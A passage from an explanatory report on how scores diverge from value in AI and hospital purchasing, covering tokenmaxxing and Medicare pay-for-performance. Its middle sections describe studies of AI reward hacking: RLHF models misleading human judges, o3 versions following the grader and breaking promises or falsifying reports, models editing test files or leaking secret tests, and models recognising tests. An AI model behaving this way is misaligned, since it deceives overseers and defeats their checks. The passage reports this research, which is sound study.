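At 60 degrees, the overconfident buyer's contract produces no surplus at all, and beyond that it costs more than it is worth.

Some work, such as training a model on questions that closely resemble the benchmark, raises the score but has no value to the buyer. If such work earns as many points per unit of effort as real improvement does, the angle between what the score rewards and what the buyer values is 45 degrees, and even the best contract loses half of the possible surplus. A hospital can similarly raise its score by recording its patients as sicker than they are, and an AI vendor can do so by counting abandoned chats as resolved.

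The angle describes what happens when a vendor tries to raise its score, whereas the correlation in the ten-vendor example describes how scores and value go together among vendors as they are now. A benchmark might correlate at 0.9 with value among companies that have never seen it, because good engineering improves both. If payment then depends on the benchmark and the easiest way to raise the score is to practise similar questions, the correlation will fall. Goodhart's law can therefore affect even a buyer who checked the measure carefully beforehand.

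The model leaves out a good deal, including that a vendor that wants a renewal or a good reference has some reason to do unscored work. Chance also affects real scores, and a cautious vendor will charge for bearing that risk. The percentages are therefore illustrative, but whatever their values, a vendor with no motive except the score will work on what is scored.

### Training a model on its grader's approval

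Developers also optimize AI models for measures. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm adjusts a model so that outputs with high grades become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people grade samples of the model's output, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their grades. The algorithm then trains the first model to score well with the reward model. Those scores are a proxy for the human grades, which are themselves a proxy for quality.

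*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. The study used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which are small and old by today's standards. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human judges then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

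After training, the judges' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly rose. The judges accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Their acceptance of wrong answers about the passages rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people judged programs mostly by running two or three simple tests. After training, the model's faulty programs could pass every test a judge wrote and still fail the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem. These programs also had more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so the judges found them harder to check by reading.

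The results on the passages are weaker evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code. The training program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward persuasive arguments but not correct answers. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was intentional, although their own paper does not mention it.

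Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy returned to about that level but did not fall as the reward rose. So the full passages explain most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning may explain why the harmful pattern disappeared.

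They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, in which the training program had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Together, the experiments are good evidence of what happens when a grader can't check the answer, but we can infer little from them about how often that happens in commercial training.

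Newer research studies what models learn about the grader itself. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that does what they want behaves the same as one that does whatever earns a high grade. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gave higher grades to one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed this. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style that the grader rewarded in its documents, the model was following the grader, a tendency the researchers call *reward-seeking*.

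They first tried the method on three models, one deliberately trained to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the models, but the one trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the documents put two of those other parties in conflict with each other. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks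 and mixed on the other two.

Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the work. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the latest version broke its promise 87% of the time. It did so 9% of the time when the documents swapped those preferences. The earliest version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Results followed a similar pattern in a second task, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report.

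Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks with no check on how they passed the tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

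The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and customers never used these versions. The method also depends on how well a model absorbs the invented documents. But the comparison between early and late versions is much stronger evidence than a model's own account of its motives. By 2026, related behaviour had appeared in tests of models close to release. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a research organization, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

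Unlike ordinary software, an AI model may behave well in a test because it has detected signs of grading, and then behave differently in daily use. Passing more tests of the same kind would not rule this out for the buyer.

### Ranking employees by tokens

In early 2026, employees at several technology companies competed to use the most AI, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". Usage was measured in *tokens*, pieces of text about four characters long that AI companies also use for billing.

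A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which tracked the token use of more than 85,000 colleagues, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. At the price Munis quotes, $5 per million tokens, the top user's tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, and the whole company's about $300 million. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The Pulse* estimates the company's total at $900 million at list prices, or more than $100 million if Meta had a large discount.

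The Claudeonomics leaderboard was unofficial, and its only prizes were titles. But Meta had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and it had introduced bonuses of 200% or more for the best performers. It also ran a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers. The employee took Claudeonomics down in April, two days after the press reported on it. The reason given on the site was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that it had not requested the removal.

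Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. Some employees built a leaderboard, KiroRank, that scored colleagues on their AI activity. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) describes staff who automated unnecessary tasks with an internal tool, MeshClaw, to show managers that they were using AI more. One employee quoted by Fortune (2026) described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

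Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May. A spokesperson said the company had never meant it to promote "AI usage for usage's sake", and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked staff to use AI to solve problems for customers and the business. The Miami Herald reports, second-hand, that Amazon replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", a count of AI-assisted code that goes into use. This is harder to inflate than token counts, because an agent can use tokens without shipping any code. But it still measures output, and a developer could raise it by splitting one change into several or shipping features nobody needs.

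Other companies focused on cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T limited employees' use of AI. Uber had spent its annual budget for some AI coding tools by April, and its chief operating officer said the company had found no clear link between higher spending on AI and successful products. *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by July companies were looking for software that sends easy requests to cheaper models. A consultant at Bain gave the example of a business with 20,000 developers who each use $200 of tokens a month, which adds up to an unplanned monthly bill of $4 million.

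Some executives defended high usage. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". That may well be true, but one excellent engineer's heavy use of AI is no evidence that a weaker engineer would improve by using more tokens. Much of the evidence for waste is also anecdotal. It comes largely from unnamed employees and does not establish what share of the tokens were wasted.

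Amazon returned to the subject in October in a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Terkowitz wrote that long-term outcomes are the best measure of an engineer's work but are slow to appear, difficult to measure and hard to separate from other trends. Managers had therefore used token counts, adoption rates and numbers of code changes, which he called "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters". If the company turned these measures into targets, it could end up with higher costs and needlessly complex software.

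He also wrote that these measures correlate well with the outputs that matter, and that Amazon expects this to continue for some time. This is consistent with his warning because, as with vendors, a correlation across teams does not show what happens when one of them tries to raise its score. Teams that use a lot of AI because it helps them will produce more, but a team that raises its token count to satisfy a manager may not. The correlation could also be partly due to capable teams adopting AI first, and only a comparison group would separate that from the effect of the tools.

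According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, Amazon now wants managers to ask the lightest AI users on their teams why they use it so little, and to check whether the heaviest users' work has increased to match their use. An engineer whose work gains nothing from current AI tools should document the reasons, which the memo describes as "a finding, not a failing". Amazon would then be using token counts to decide where to look, and leaving the judgment to someone who knows the work.

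### When a measure survives pressure

A measure is most reliable when the easiest way to improve it is to improve the outcome. In the rerun of the passage experiment, a model with access to the full text could raise its reward by answering correctly, and its accuracy rose. Correctness also improved when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, which for the programs meant passing all the tests instead of the two easiest. Those models' wrong outputs misled the judges far less often.

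Even a thorough set of tests fails if the model can edit the test files, as the Redwood models did, so whoever owns the measure has to prevent the model from changing it. People can game measures too. A support company can lower its rate of repeat contacts by hiding the contact form, though not just by writing more politely. Before relying on a measure, a buyer can ask staff how they would improve the score if they didn't care about customers. If they quickly think of an easy way, the vendor probably will too.

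Random checks help when the accurate measure is too expensive to use every time. Suppose a vendor would gain $50,000 by inflating its score, and the buyer rechecks one contract in ten at random. If a recheck always exposes the inflation and cancels the gain, the vendor still profits on average from cheating unless the additional penalty exceeds $450,000. Rechecking one contract in three lowers that threshold to $100,000.

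Random scoring can also lead a vendor to spread its effort across tasks. Each quarter, after the vendor has done its work, the hospital in the earlier example could randomly pick either layout or allergies to score, with allergies twice as likely to be picked. A vendor that cares only about its average income would then divide its effort exactly as the hospital wants. A more cautious vendor would charge extra for the uncertainty.

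Random checks of AI models work only if the checked cases look like all the others. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models, including GPT-5.5, that recognized an experiment as a test and chose their answers accordingly. A reviewer can avoid this problem by drawing past cases at random from the system's live work, because the model handled those cases before anyone selected them.

A measure also stays informative when little depends on it. In the model above, useful effort grows in proportion to the payment per point, but the waste from useless effort grows with the square of that payment. Halving the payment therefore halves the useful work and removes three-quarters of the waste. The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon suggest that employers can misjudge how much depends on a measure, since employees competed for titles and their managers' good opinion even though there was no prize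 money.

Low stakes also have a drawback, because a score with no consequences gives the vendor no reason to improve and the buyer no ground for refusing a bad product. A buyer can get some of the benefits of both high and low stakes by tying payment to the measure that is hardest to fake and keeping measures that are easier to fake, such as usage, out of the contract. Nobody then gains by inflating the usage figures, and the buyer can use them to help explain why the measure tied to payment changed.

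## What did paying hospitals to report and follow processes achieve?

Medicare, the US public insurer for people 65 and over and some disabled people, started paying hospitals to submit quality data in 2004. It later made part of their pay depend on scores, which at first mostly measured how often staff took recommended steps. Some hospitals reported the same measures without any bonus, and others were exempt, so researchers had comparison groups that AI buyers seldom have. The bonuses raised process scores a little faster for a few years, but had little or no detectable effect on deaths.

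### How Medicare paid

The first programme was pay-for-reporting. Under a 2003 law, a hospital that did not submit data on ten process measures lost 0.4 percentage points of its annual Medicare payment increase, and a 2005 law raised the loss to 2 points. A hospital receiving $50 million a year from Medicare would lose $200,000 at the lower rate and $1 million at the higher one. *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) lists the ten measures, which covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They included giving aspirin when a heart attack patient arrived and starting antibiotics promptly for pneumonia. A hospital that gave aspirin to 60% of arriving heart attack patients earned as much for reporting it as one that gave it to 99%, although Medicare published both figures on its Hospital Compare website. Nearly all acute care hospitals took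 part.

From 2003 to 2009, Medicare also tested bonuses in a project run by Premier, a not-for-profit alliance of hospitals. About 260 hospitals volunteered. Premier scored them on about 30 measures, mostly process measures, covering heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacement. *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance* (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013) reports that hospitals in the top tenth received a bonus of 2% of Medicare payments, and the next tenth received 1%. California Healthline's *Study* reports that 115 hospitals shared $8.7 million for the second year, an average of about $76,000 each.

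In October 2012, Medicare extended pay-for-performance to about 3,000 hospitals through Hospital Value-Based Purchasing. GAO's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (2015), an official evaluation for Congress, explains that Medicare withheld a percentage of each hospital's payments and redistributed the money according to scores, so some hospitals' penalties funded others' bonuses. The amount withheld rose from 1% in 2013 to 2% in 2017. Medicare scored each measure on the hospital's level or its improvement, whichever score was higher. Process measures made up 70% of the total score in 2013 and 20% in 2015, as Medicare added measures of deaths and costs.

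Most hospitals had little to gain or lose. In 2015, Medicare withheld 1.5% of affected payments, so a hospital with $12 million a year in those payments would have had $180,000 withheld. If its scores earned back $218,000, it came out $38,000 ahead, close to the median bonus of $39,000. The median penalty was $56,000.

### Effects on scores

In January 2007, Premier announced that its hospitals had improved overall quality by 11.8% and saved the lives of 1,284 heart attack patients, according to the medical magazine Patient Care. The improvement figure compares the hospitals with their own past performance, so it includes gains that were happening at the time for reasons other than the bonuses.

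A study led by Peter Lindenauer, published the same week, compared 207 Premier hospitals with 406 hospitals that reported the same measures without bonuses. After adjustment for starting scores and other differences, the bonuses accounted for gains of 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points in the combined process scores over two years. Premier hospitals that started in the lowest fifth gained 16.1 points, while those in the highest fifth gained 1.9. The low scorers had more room to improve, and some had probably had an unlucky first year. In *An Environmental Scan of Pay for Performance in the Hospital Setting*, a review for the US health department, Damberg, Sorbero and colleagues considered Lindenauer's study the strongest evidence available in 2007. Six of the nine published studies they found had no comparison group.

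The lead did not last. *The Effect of Pay-for-Performance in Hospitals* (Rachel Werner and colleagues, 2011) compared 260 Premier hospitals with 780 others and found that their scores were almost identical by the fifth year. *The Impact of Financial Incentives on Early and Late Adopters* (Bonfrer, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 214 hospitals that had joined Premier's project with 975 similar ones that faced bonuses and penalties only under the national programme. Over a decade, process scores rose from 92 to 98 out of 100 in the first group and from 90 to 98 in the second.

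The national programme added almost nothing. Andrew Ryan and colleagues published the best-known evaluation in 2017 and estimated that process scores rose by 0.08 standard deviations more in participating hospitals than in exempt ones over the first four years, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients' ratings of their care did no better. Process scores had little room to rise because, according to GAO, the median hospital was already at or near 100% on every process measure when the programme began. AHA (2017), the hospitals' trade association, replied that Ryan's result "should not be surprising", because hospitals had been reporting most of these measures publicly for years. That is a fair defence of the hospitals, but it also means that Medicare based most of the first year's score on things they already did.

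Public reporting may have caused much of the earlier rise. Hospital managers told Damberg and colleagues that it had forced their boards to watch quality more closely and provide resources for it. That effect is hard to estimate because almost every hospital reported, leaving few for comparison.

### Effects on deaths

Ashish Jha and colleagues tested in 2012 whether Premier's bonuses saved lives. They compared 252 Premier hospitals with 3,363 that only reported, using Medicare records for more than six million patients treated between 2003 and 2009. According to a summary by Irshad and colleagues, about 12% of patients in both groups died within 30 days at the start, and the rate then fell by about 0.04 percentage points a quarter in both.

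Premier had rewarded survival itself for heart attacks and bypass surgery, but Harvard Gazette's *Paying hospitals to improve doesn't work* reports that the bonus hospitals did no better on these two conditions either. Hospitals with initially high death rates, which had the most to gain, improved no faster than similar hospitals without bonuses. Jha's team acknowledged that the Premier hospitals had volunteered, and that 90% of them were private non-profits, compared with 61% of the others. But volunteers probably care more about quality than the average hospital does, which should have made the bonuses look more effective than they were. Premier told HealthLeaders, a trade magazine, that its hospitals had raised their quality scores by 18.6%, and that "the jury is still out" on whether such measures improve outcomes like mortality.

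The national programme gave similar results. Figueroa, Tsugawa and colleagues (2016), in *Association between the Value-Based Purchasing pay for performance program and patient mortality*, found no evidence that it had reduced deaths in its first years. Before the programme began, mortality was falling by 0.13 percentage points a quarter in the hospitals that would take part and by 0.14 in the exempt ones. Afterwards, the declines slowed to 0.03 in the participating hospitals and 0.01 in the exempt ones. An evaluator who looked only at the participating hospitals might have concluded that the programme did harm.

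The only improvement Ryan's team found was in deaths among pneumonia patients, which fell by 0.43 percentage points more in participating hospitals, or about four deaths per thousand patients. The estimates for heart failure and heart attack also pointed towards fewer deaths, but chance could explain both, and the heart attack estimate was very imprecise. The pneumonia result could reflect a real benefit or a change in record-keeping. If a hospital starts recording its sickest pneumonia patients under sepsis, its pneumonia death rate will fall.

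Medicare objected to using exempt hospitals as the comparison group. Long, Poyer and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital Quality and Hospital Value-Based Purchasing*, noted that exempt hospitals transferred 29% of their patients elsewhere, while participating hospitals transferred 11%. Many exempt hospitals are very small and rural, so the criticism has some merit. Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues (2019), in *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program*, avoided the problem by comparing participating hospitals that had a lot to lose with others that had little to lose, and found no difference in deaths. Bonfrer and colleagues also avoided relying on exempt hospitals, by comparing hospitals that had faced incentives for a decade with those that had faced them for less than three years. Mortality at the end of 2013 was 9.9% in both groups, according to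 The Hospitalist, a newspaper for hospital doctors.

Reporting without bonuses also seems to have done little for survival. In 2012, Ryan and two colleagues compared deaths after the launch of Hospital Compare with the trend before it. They found a modest improvement for heart failure and none for heart attack or pneumonia.

### Why better scores saved so few lives

The simplest explanation is that giving a treatment to a few more patients barely changes the overall death rate. Suppose a treatment lowers a patient's risk of death from 12% to 10.8%, and a bonus leads hospitals to give it to four more patients in every hundred, which is about the largest gain that Lindenauer's team measured. The death rate then falls by 0.048 percentage points, or one death in about 2,100 patients. Even a randomized trial would need about seven million patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a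 difference that small. Jha's study therefore shows only that the bonuses did not save enough lives to detect, and can't show that the extra aspirin was useless.

Process scores are also a weak guide to which hospitals keep patients alive. Bradley, Herrin and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, compared 962 hospitals and found that all the heart attack measures together explained 6.0% of the variation in death rates between hospitals. For a single score, that would mean a correlation of about 0.24, weaker than the 0.3 in the earlier example of ten vendors. Treatments that work can still produce a low figure. If nearly every hospital gives aspirin, for example, aspirin can't explain why some hospitals have fewer deaths than others.

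Werner and Bradlow (2006) make the same point using death rates in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*. They ranked 3,657 hospitals by score and compared those at the 25th and 75th percentiles. For heart attacks, the death rate at the higher-scoring hospitals was 0.6 percentage points lower at 30 days and 1.2 points lower at one year. The gaps for heart failure were 0.2 points or less. Jha's earlier research is more favourable to the measures. The Commonwealth Fund (2007), a health research foundation, reports that high scorers had 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each of the three conditions. If 12% of patients die at an ordinary hospital, that is a reduction of roughly 0.7 to 1.6 points.

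Even those gaps are larger than what a hospital would gain by raising its score. Werner and colleagues compared the differences between hospitals with what clinical trials of the same treatments would predict, and for most heart attack measures the actual differences were three times as large. So about two-thirds of the advantage came from something unmeasured, perhaps better nursing or more experienced cardiologists. Hospitals that reliably give aspirin tend to do other things well too, but paying a hospital to give more aspirin does not improve its nursing. A hospital that moved from the lower rank to the higher one only by doing the measured steps would therefore reduce one-year deaths by around 0.4 points, not 1.2.

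Once most hospitals were near the ceiling, the scores hardly distinguished between them. In the national programme, the points for a hospital's level on a measure depended on a threshold, which was the median hospital's score in an earlier period, and a benchmark, which was the average for the best tenth. A hospital between the two received

9 × (score − threshold) ÷ (benchmark − threshold) + 0.5

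points out of ten, before rounding. Suppose the threshold is 97% and the benchmark is 100%. A hospital that chooses the right antibiotic for 99 patients out of 100 gets 6.5 points, and one that does so for 98 gets 3.5, so a single patient is worth three points. If every hospital had exactly the same 98% chance of choosing correctly, luck alone would spread their scores by about 1.4 percentage points (one standard deviation), or about four points out of ten. A hospital could win or lose its bonus this way without doing anything differently.

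### Better records and unchanged care

Scores can also rise because staff write down more of what they do. Hospitals told Damberg and colleagues that employees still copied much of the data by hand from paper records, and both the hospitals and the programmes' sponsors admitted that checks on accuracy were weak. Some measures were particularly easy to satisfy through record-keeping alone. For example, a nurse could record that a patient with heart failure had received discharge instructions whether or not the patient understood them. None of the evaluations of Premier separates real improvement from better record-keeping, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the early gain in scores.

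Surgical checklists provide clearer evidence. In 2009, researchers working with the World Health Organization reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals around the world when teams began using a checklist. It required them to pause and confirm details such as the patient's identity, the procedure and whether antibiotics had been given. The Canadian province of Ontario then promoted the checklist and from 2010 required hospitals to publish how often they used it. Hospitals there reported using it in nearly every operation.

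*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months afterwards, using data on 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that chance could explain, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

Checklists may still help patients despite this result. The study had no comparison group, three months is a short time to change how a surgical team works, and the data are compatible with up to a 20% reduction in the odds of death. In 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues published a randomized study in two Norwegian hospitals, where complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% when teams began using the checklist. But Ontario could not have told from its compliance figures whether patients benefited, because the figures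 were almost perfect either way.

A likely reason is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the steps. Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations for *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), at a children's hospital that reported 100% compliance with the part of the checklist done before the first cut. On average, teams carried out four of the 13 steps in that part. Ontario's hospitals may have followed their checklists more closely, but the province couldn't tell because it relied on the hospitals' own reports.

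### A target that encouraged misdiagnosis

One of Medicare's original measures made some care worse. It gave hospitals credit for starting antibiotics within four hours of a pneumonia patient's arrival. Speed matters in pneumonia, but doctors often can't be sure of the diagnosis within four hours. Treating a pneumonia patient late lowered a hospital's score, but giving unnecessary antibiotics to a patient with heart failure didn't, so the safe choice for the hospital was to treat anyone who might have pneumonia.

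Manreet Kanwar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, examined 518 patients admitted to one hospital with a pneumonia diagnosis, some before the four-hour rule for giving antibiotics and some after it. The share who received antibiotics in time rose from 54% to 66%, which would have looked like progress on a dashboard, but the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. This before-and-after comparison at a single hospital can't show how common the problem was nationally. Medicare later extended the limit to six hours and eventually dropped the measure.

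Counting the patients who received antibiotics without having pneumonia would have been an inexpensive guardrail measure and would have shown the damage within months. The same worry has come up with Medicare's sepsis measure. *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure*, a debate between infection specialists, cites the sepsis measure's effect on broad-spectrum antibiotic use as an example of an unintended consequence.

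### Two English programmes with better results

In October 2008, all 24 eligible hospital trusts in the north-west of England joined Advancing Quality, a programme modelled on Premier's. According to *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, the programme scored the trusts on 25 process measures and three outcomes, and in the first year paid bonuses of 4% to the top quarter of hospitals and 2% to the next quarter.

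In 2012, Matt Sutton and colleagues evaluated the first 18 months. They compared deaths from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia with deaths from other conditions in the same hospitals, and with deaths in the rest of England. Mortality for the three rewarded conditions fell by 1.3 percentage points more than expected, or about 890 fewer deaths, with the clearest improvement in pneumonia. The overall fall was more than 25 times the one in the arithmetic example above. If the improvement was real, it must have come from much more than a few extra patients receiving the measured treatments.

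The advantage then disappeared. Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014), in *Long-Term Effect of Hospital Pay for Performance on Mortality in England*, followed the same hospitals for 42 months. Deaths from the rewarded conditions kept falling in the north-west, but in the later period they fell faster elsewhere, and by the end the difference was negligible. In that later period, deaths from conditions without bonuses fell faster in the north-west. Its hospitals may have applied what they learned to other patients. The programme also replaced its bonuses with penalties after 18 months, which may have weakened its effect.

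There is also some doubt about the early success. *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies* reanalysed Sutton's data using a method that gives more weight to comparison hospitals whose earlier death rates resembled those in the north-west. It found no significant reduction in deaths from the rewarded conditions. Two reasonable ways of building a comparison group gave different results from the same records, which is a good reason for buyers to use random assignment where they can.

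The evidence for England's hip fracture tariff is stronger. From 2010, the National Health Service paid hospitals a supplement for each older hip fracture patient, but only if the patient's care met every condition on a short list, including surgery within 36 hours and assessment by a specialist in the care of older people. The supplement was £445 at first and later rose to £1,335. David Metcalfe and colleagues (2019), in *Pay for Performance and Hip Fracture Outcomes*, compared more than a million patients in England with about 117,000 in Scotland, which had no such payment. The 30-day death rate fell by 1.7 percentage points more in England, and the researchers attributed 7,600 fewer deaths to the programme by 2016.

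The table gives each estimate with its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A minus sign means fewer deaths in the hospitals with incentives. The Premier figure is the difference in death rates at the end, and the others compare changes over time.

| Programme | Patients | Difference in deaths (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
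| Premier, after six years | Four conditions combined | +0.08 | −0.30 to +0.46 |
| Value-Based Purchasing, first four years | Heart attack | −0.28 | −1.72 to +1.15 |
| Value-Based Purchasing, first four years | Heart failure | −0.21 | −0.53 to +0.11 |
| Value-Based Purchasing, first four years | Pneumonia | −0.43 | −0.71 to −0.15 |
| Advancing Quality, first 18 months | Three conditions combined | −1.3 | −2.1 to −0.4 |
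| Advancing Quality, by 42 months | Three conditions combined | −0.1 | −0.6 to +0.3 |
| Hip fracture tariff | Hip fracture | −1.7 | −2.0 to −1.2 |

The interval for hip fractures is narrow because there were many patients, but it does not account for other differences between England and Scotland. England also had a national audit, begun in 2007, that showed hospitals how their hip fracture care compared with others', and some of the effect attributed to the tariff may be due to the audit.

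### What made the English programmes different

American researchers often blame the small size of the bonuses. Justin Dimick, who worked with Ryan on the 2017 evaluation, says in the University of Michigan's *Hospital value-based purchasing program falls short of goals* that the measures were too complex and the incentives "likely too small". Advancing Quality's bonuses were twice as large as Premier's in percentage terms, and went to half of its hospitals, compared with a fifth of Premier's.

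But much larger payments have also disappointed. From 2004, British family doctors could earn a substantial part of their income from 146 quality indicators. Irshad and colleagues report that the doctors collected nearly 97% of the available points and earned an average of £25,000 more each. In a 2016 study, Ryan and colleagues compared UK death rates with those of similar countries and found no significant reduction in deaths from the conditions the scheme targeted. This isn't a perfect test, because family doctors' work may take longer to affect survival than hospital care does. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that Medicare only needed to pay more.

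Who received the money may have mattered. In Advancing Quality, bonuses went to the clinical teams that had earned them, whereas American hospitals received theirs as a slightly higher payment for each patient, which a doctor on the ward would probably not notice. Staff from the English hospitals also met regularly to compare methods. Because these features were introduced together, the evaluations can't show which of them helped, if any did.

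The hip fracture tariff, by contrast, paid for early surgery and specialist care for frail patients, which plausibly affect survival. At first most patients did not receive all the required care, so there was a lot to improve. Hospitals could hardly meet the conditions by filling in forms more carefully. They had to free up operating theatres and find specialists, and staff would have had to falsify the recorded time of an operation to make a late one count. Each patient also counted separately, so a hospital that was far from the best in the country could still earn money by treating its next patient properly.

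### What reporting costs

Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore reported 162 quality measures to outside organizations in 2018, according to *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023) by Anirudh Saraswathula and colleagues. The reporting took about 108,000 hours of staff time, equivalent to about 52 full-time employees, and cost about $5.6 million including vendor fees, an average of almost $35,000 per measure. That average is close to the median hospital's entire bonus from Value-Based Purchasing in 2015, although Johns Hopkins is much larger than the median hospital and reports to many organizations besides Medicare.

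Reporting a measure cost a hospital about $34,000 a year if staff had to read patients' charts, but about $1,900 if software extracted the data from electronic records. Payers have costs too. Advancing Quality cost £13 million in its first 18 months, of which less than half went on bonuses and most of the rest went on running the programme.

Hospitals use some of this information themselves, so not all of the money is wasted. But the staff who collect it are often nurses and quality specialists who could otherwise be improving care.

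### What carries over to AI purchasing

Paying hospitals to report data was the clearest success. Almost every hospital reported when 2 percentage points of its annual payment increase depended on it. No payment depended on the answers in the AI FactSheets discussed earlier, and more than half of them gave no performance results. An agency would probably get many more figures if it withheld a small part of the price until it received them. It would have to define the measures as exactly as Medicare did, or it would get more of the vague figures that some FactSheets contained.

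Process measures are riskier to copy. Clinical trials supported Medicare's measures, which still had no clear effect on deaths. The usual process measure for an AI tool is how often staff use it, and few buyers have anything like a trial showing that using their tool more improves results. At Alibaba, agents used the assistant's suggestions almost as often when its diagnosis was wrong as when it was right. A hospital that bought such a tool and aimed for 98% usage could hit that target without a clear improvement in results, as Ontario did with checklists.

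AI that reads charts could bring the cost of many measures down towards the $1,900 that Johns Hopkins paid for its electronic ones. But AI that drafts notes can add a line about discharge instructions to every patient's record, so documentation scores could jump on the day a hospital installs it.

Most hospitals stood to gain or lose less than half a percent of the affected Medicare payments, and Medicare was not going to stop using them. An AI vendor can lose the whole contract, so it will probably respond far more strongly, both by improving its product and by finding ways to raise its score without improving the product. The weak American results therefore don't mean that a demanding AI contract would have no effect.

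A buyer of AI can also get better evidence than Medicare had. Medicare applied its programme nationally, so researchers had only the hospitals that the law exempted as a comparison group. A company can assign an AI assistant at random, as Alibaba did, and count outcomes such as repeat contacts, which are far more common than deaths and appear within days.

The hip fracture tariff is the most promising model, but it worked with organizations that controlled the whole course of treatment. A hospital that loses £1,335 because a patient waited two days for surgery can open another operating theatre. The vendor of software that spots fractures on X-rays can flag the patient within seconds, but doesn't control when the surgeon operates. If its payment depended on surgery within 36 hours, it would lose money over delays it couldn't prevent, and would raise its price to cover that risk.

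## Does paying for outcomes work better than paying for processes?

Hospitals raised their process scores without clearly saving lives. Paying for outcomes avoids rewarding steps that help nobody, but outcomes also depend on luck, on the people a provider serves and on events it can't control, so the money can go to the wrong provider. Outcome payments have a mixed record. The clearest success, a school programme in India, tied most of the payment to an effect measured in a randomized trial.

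### Medicare's penalties for readmissions

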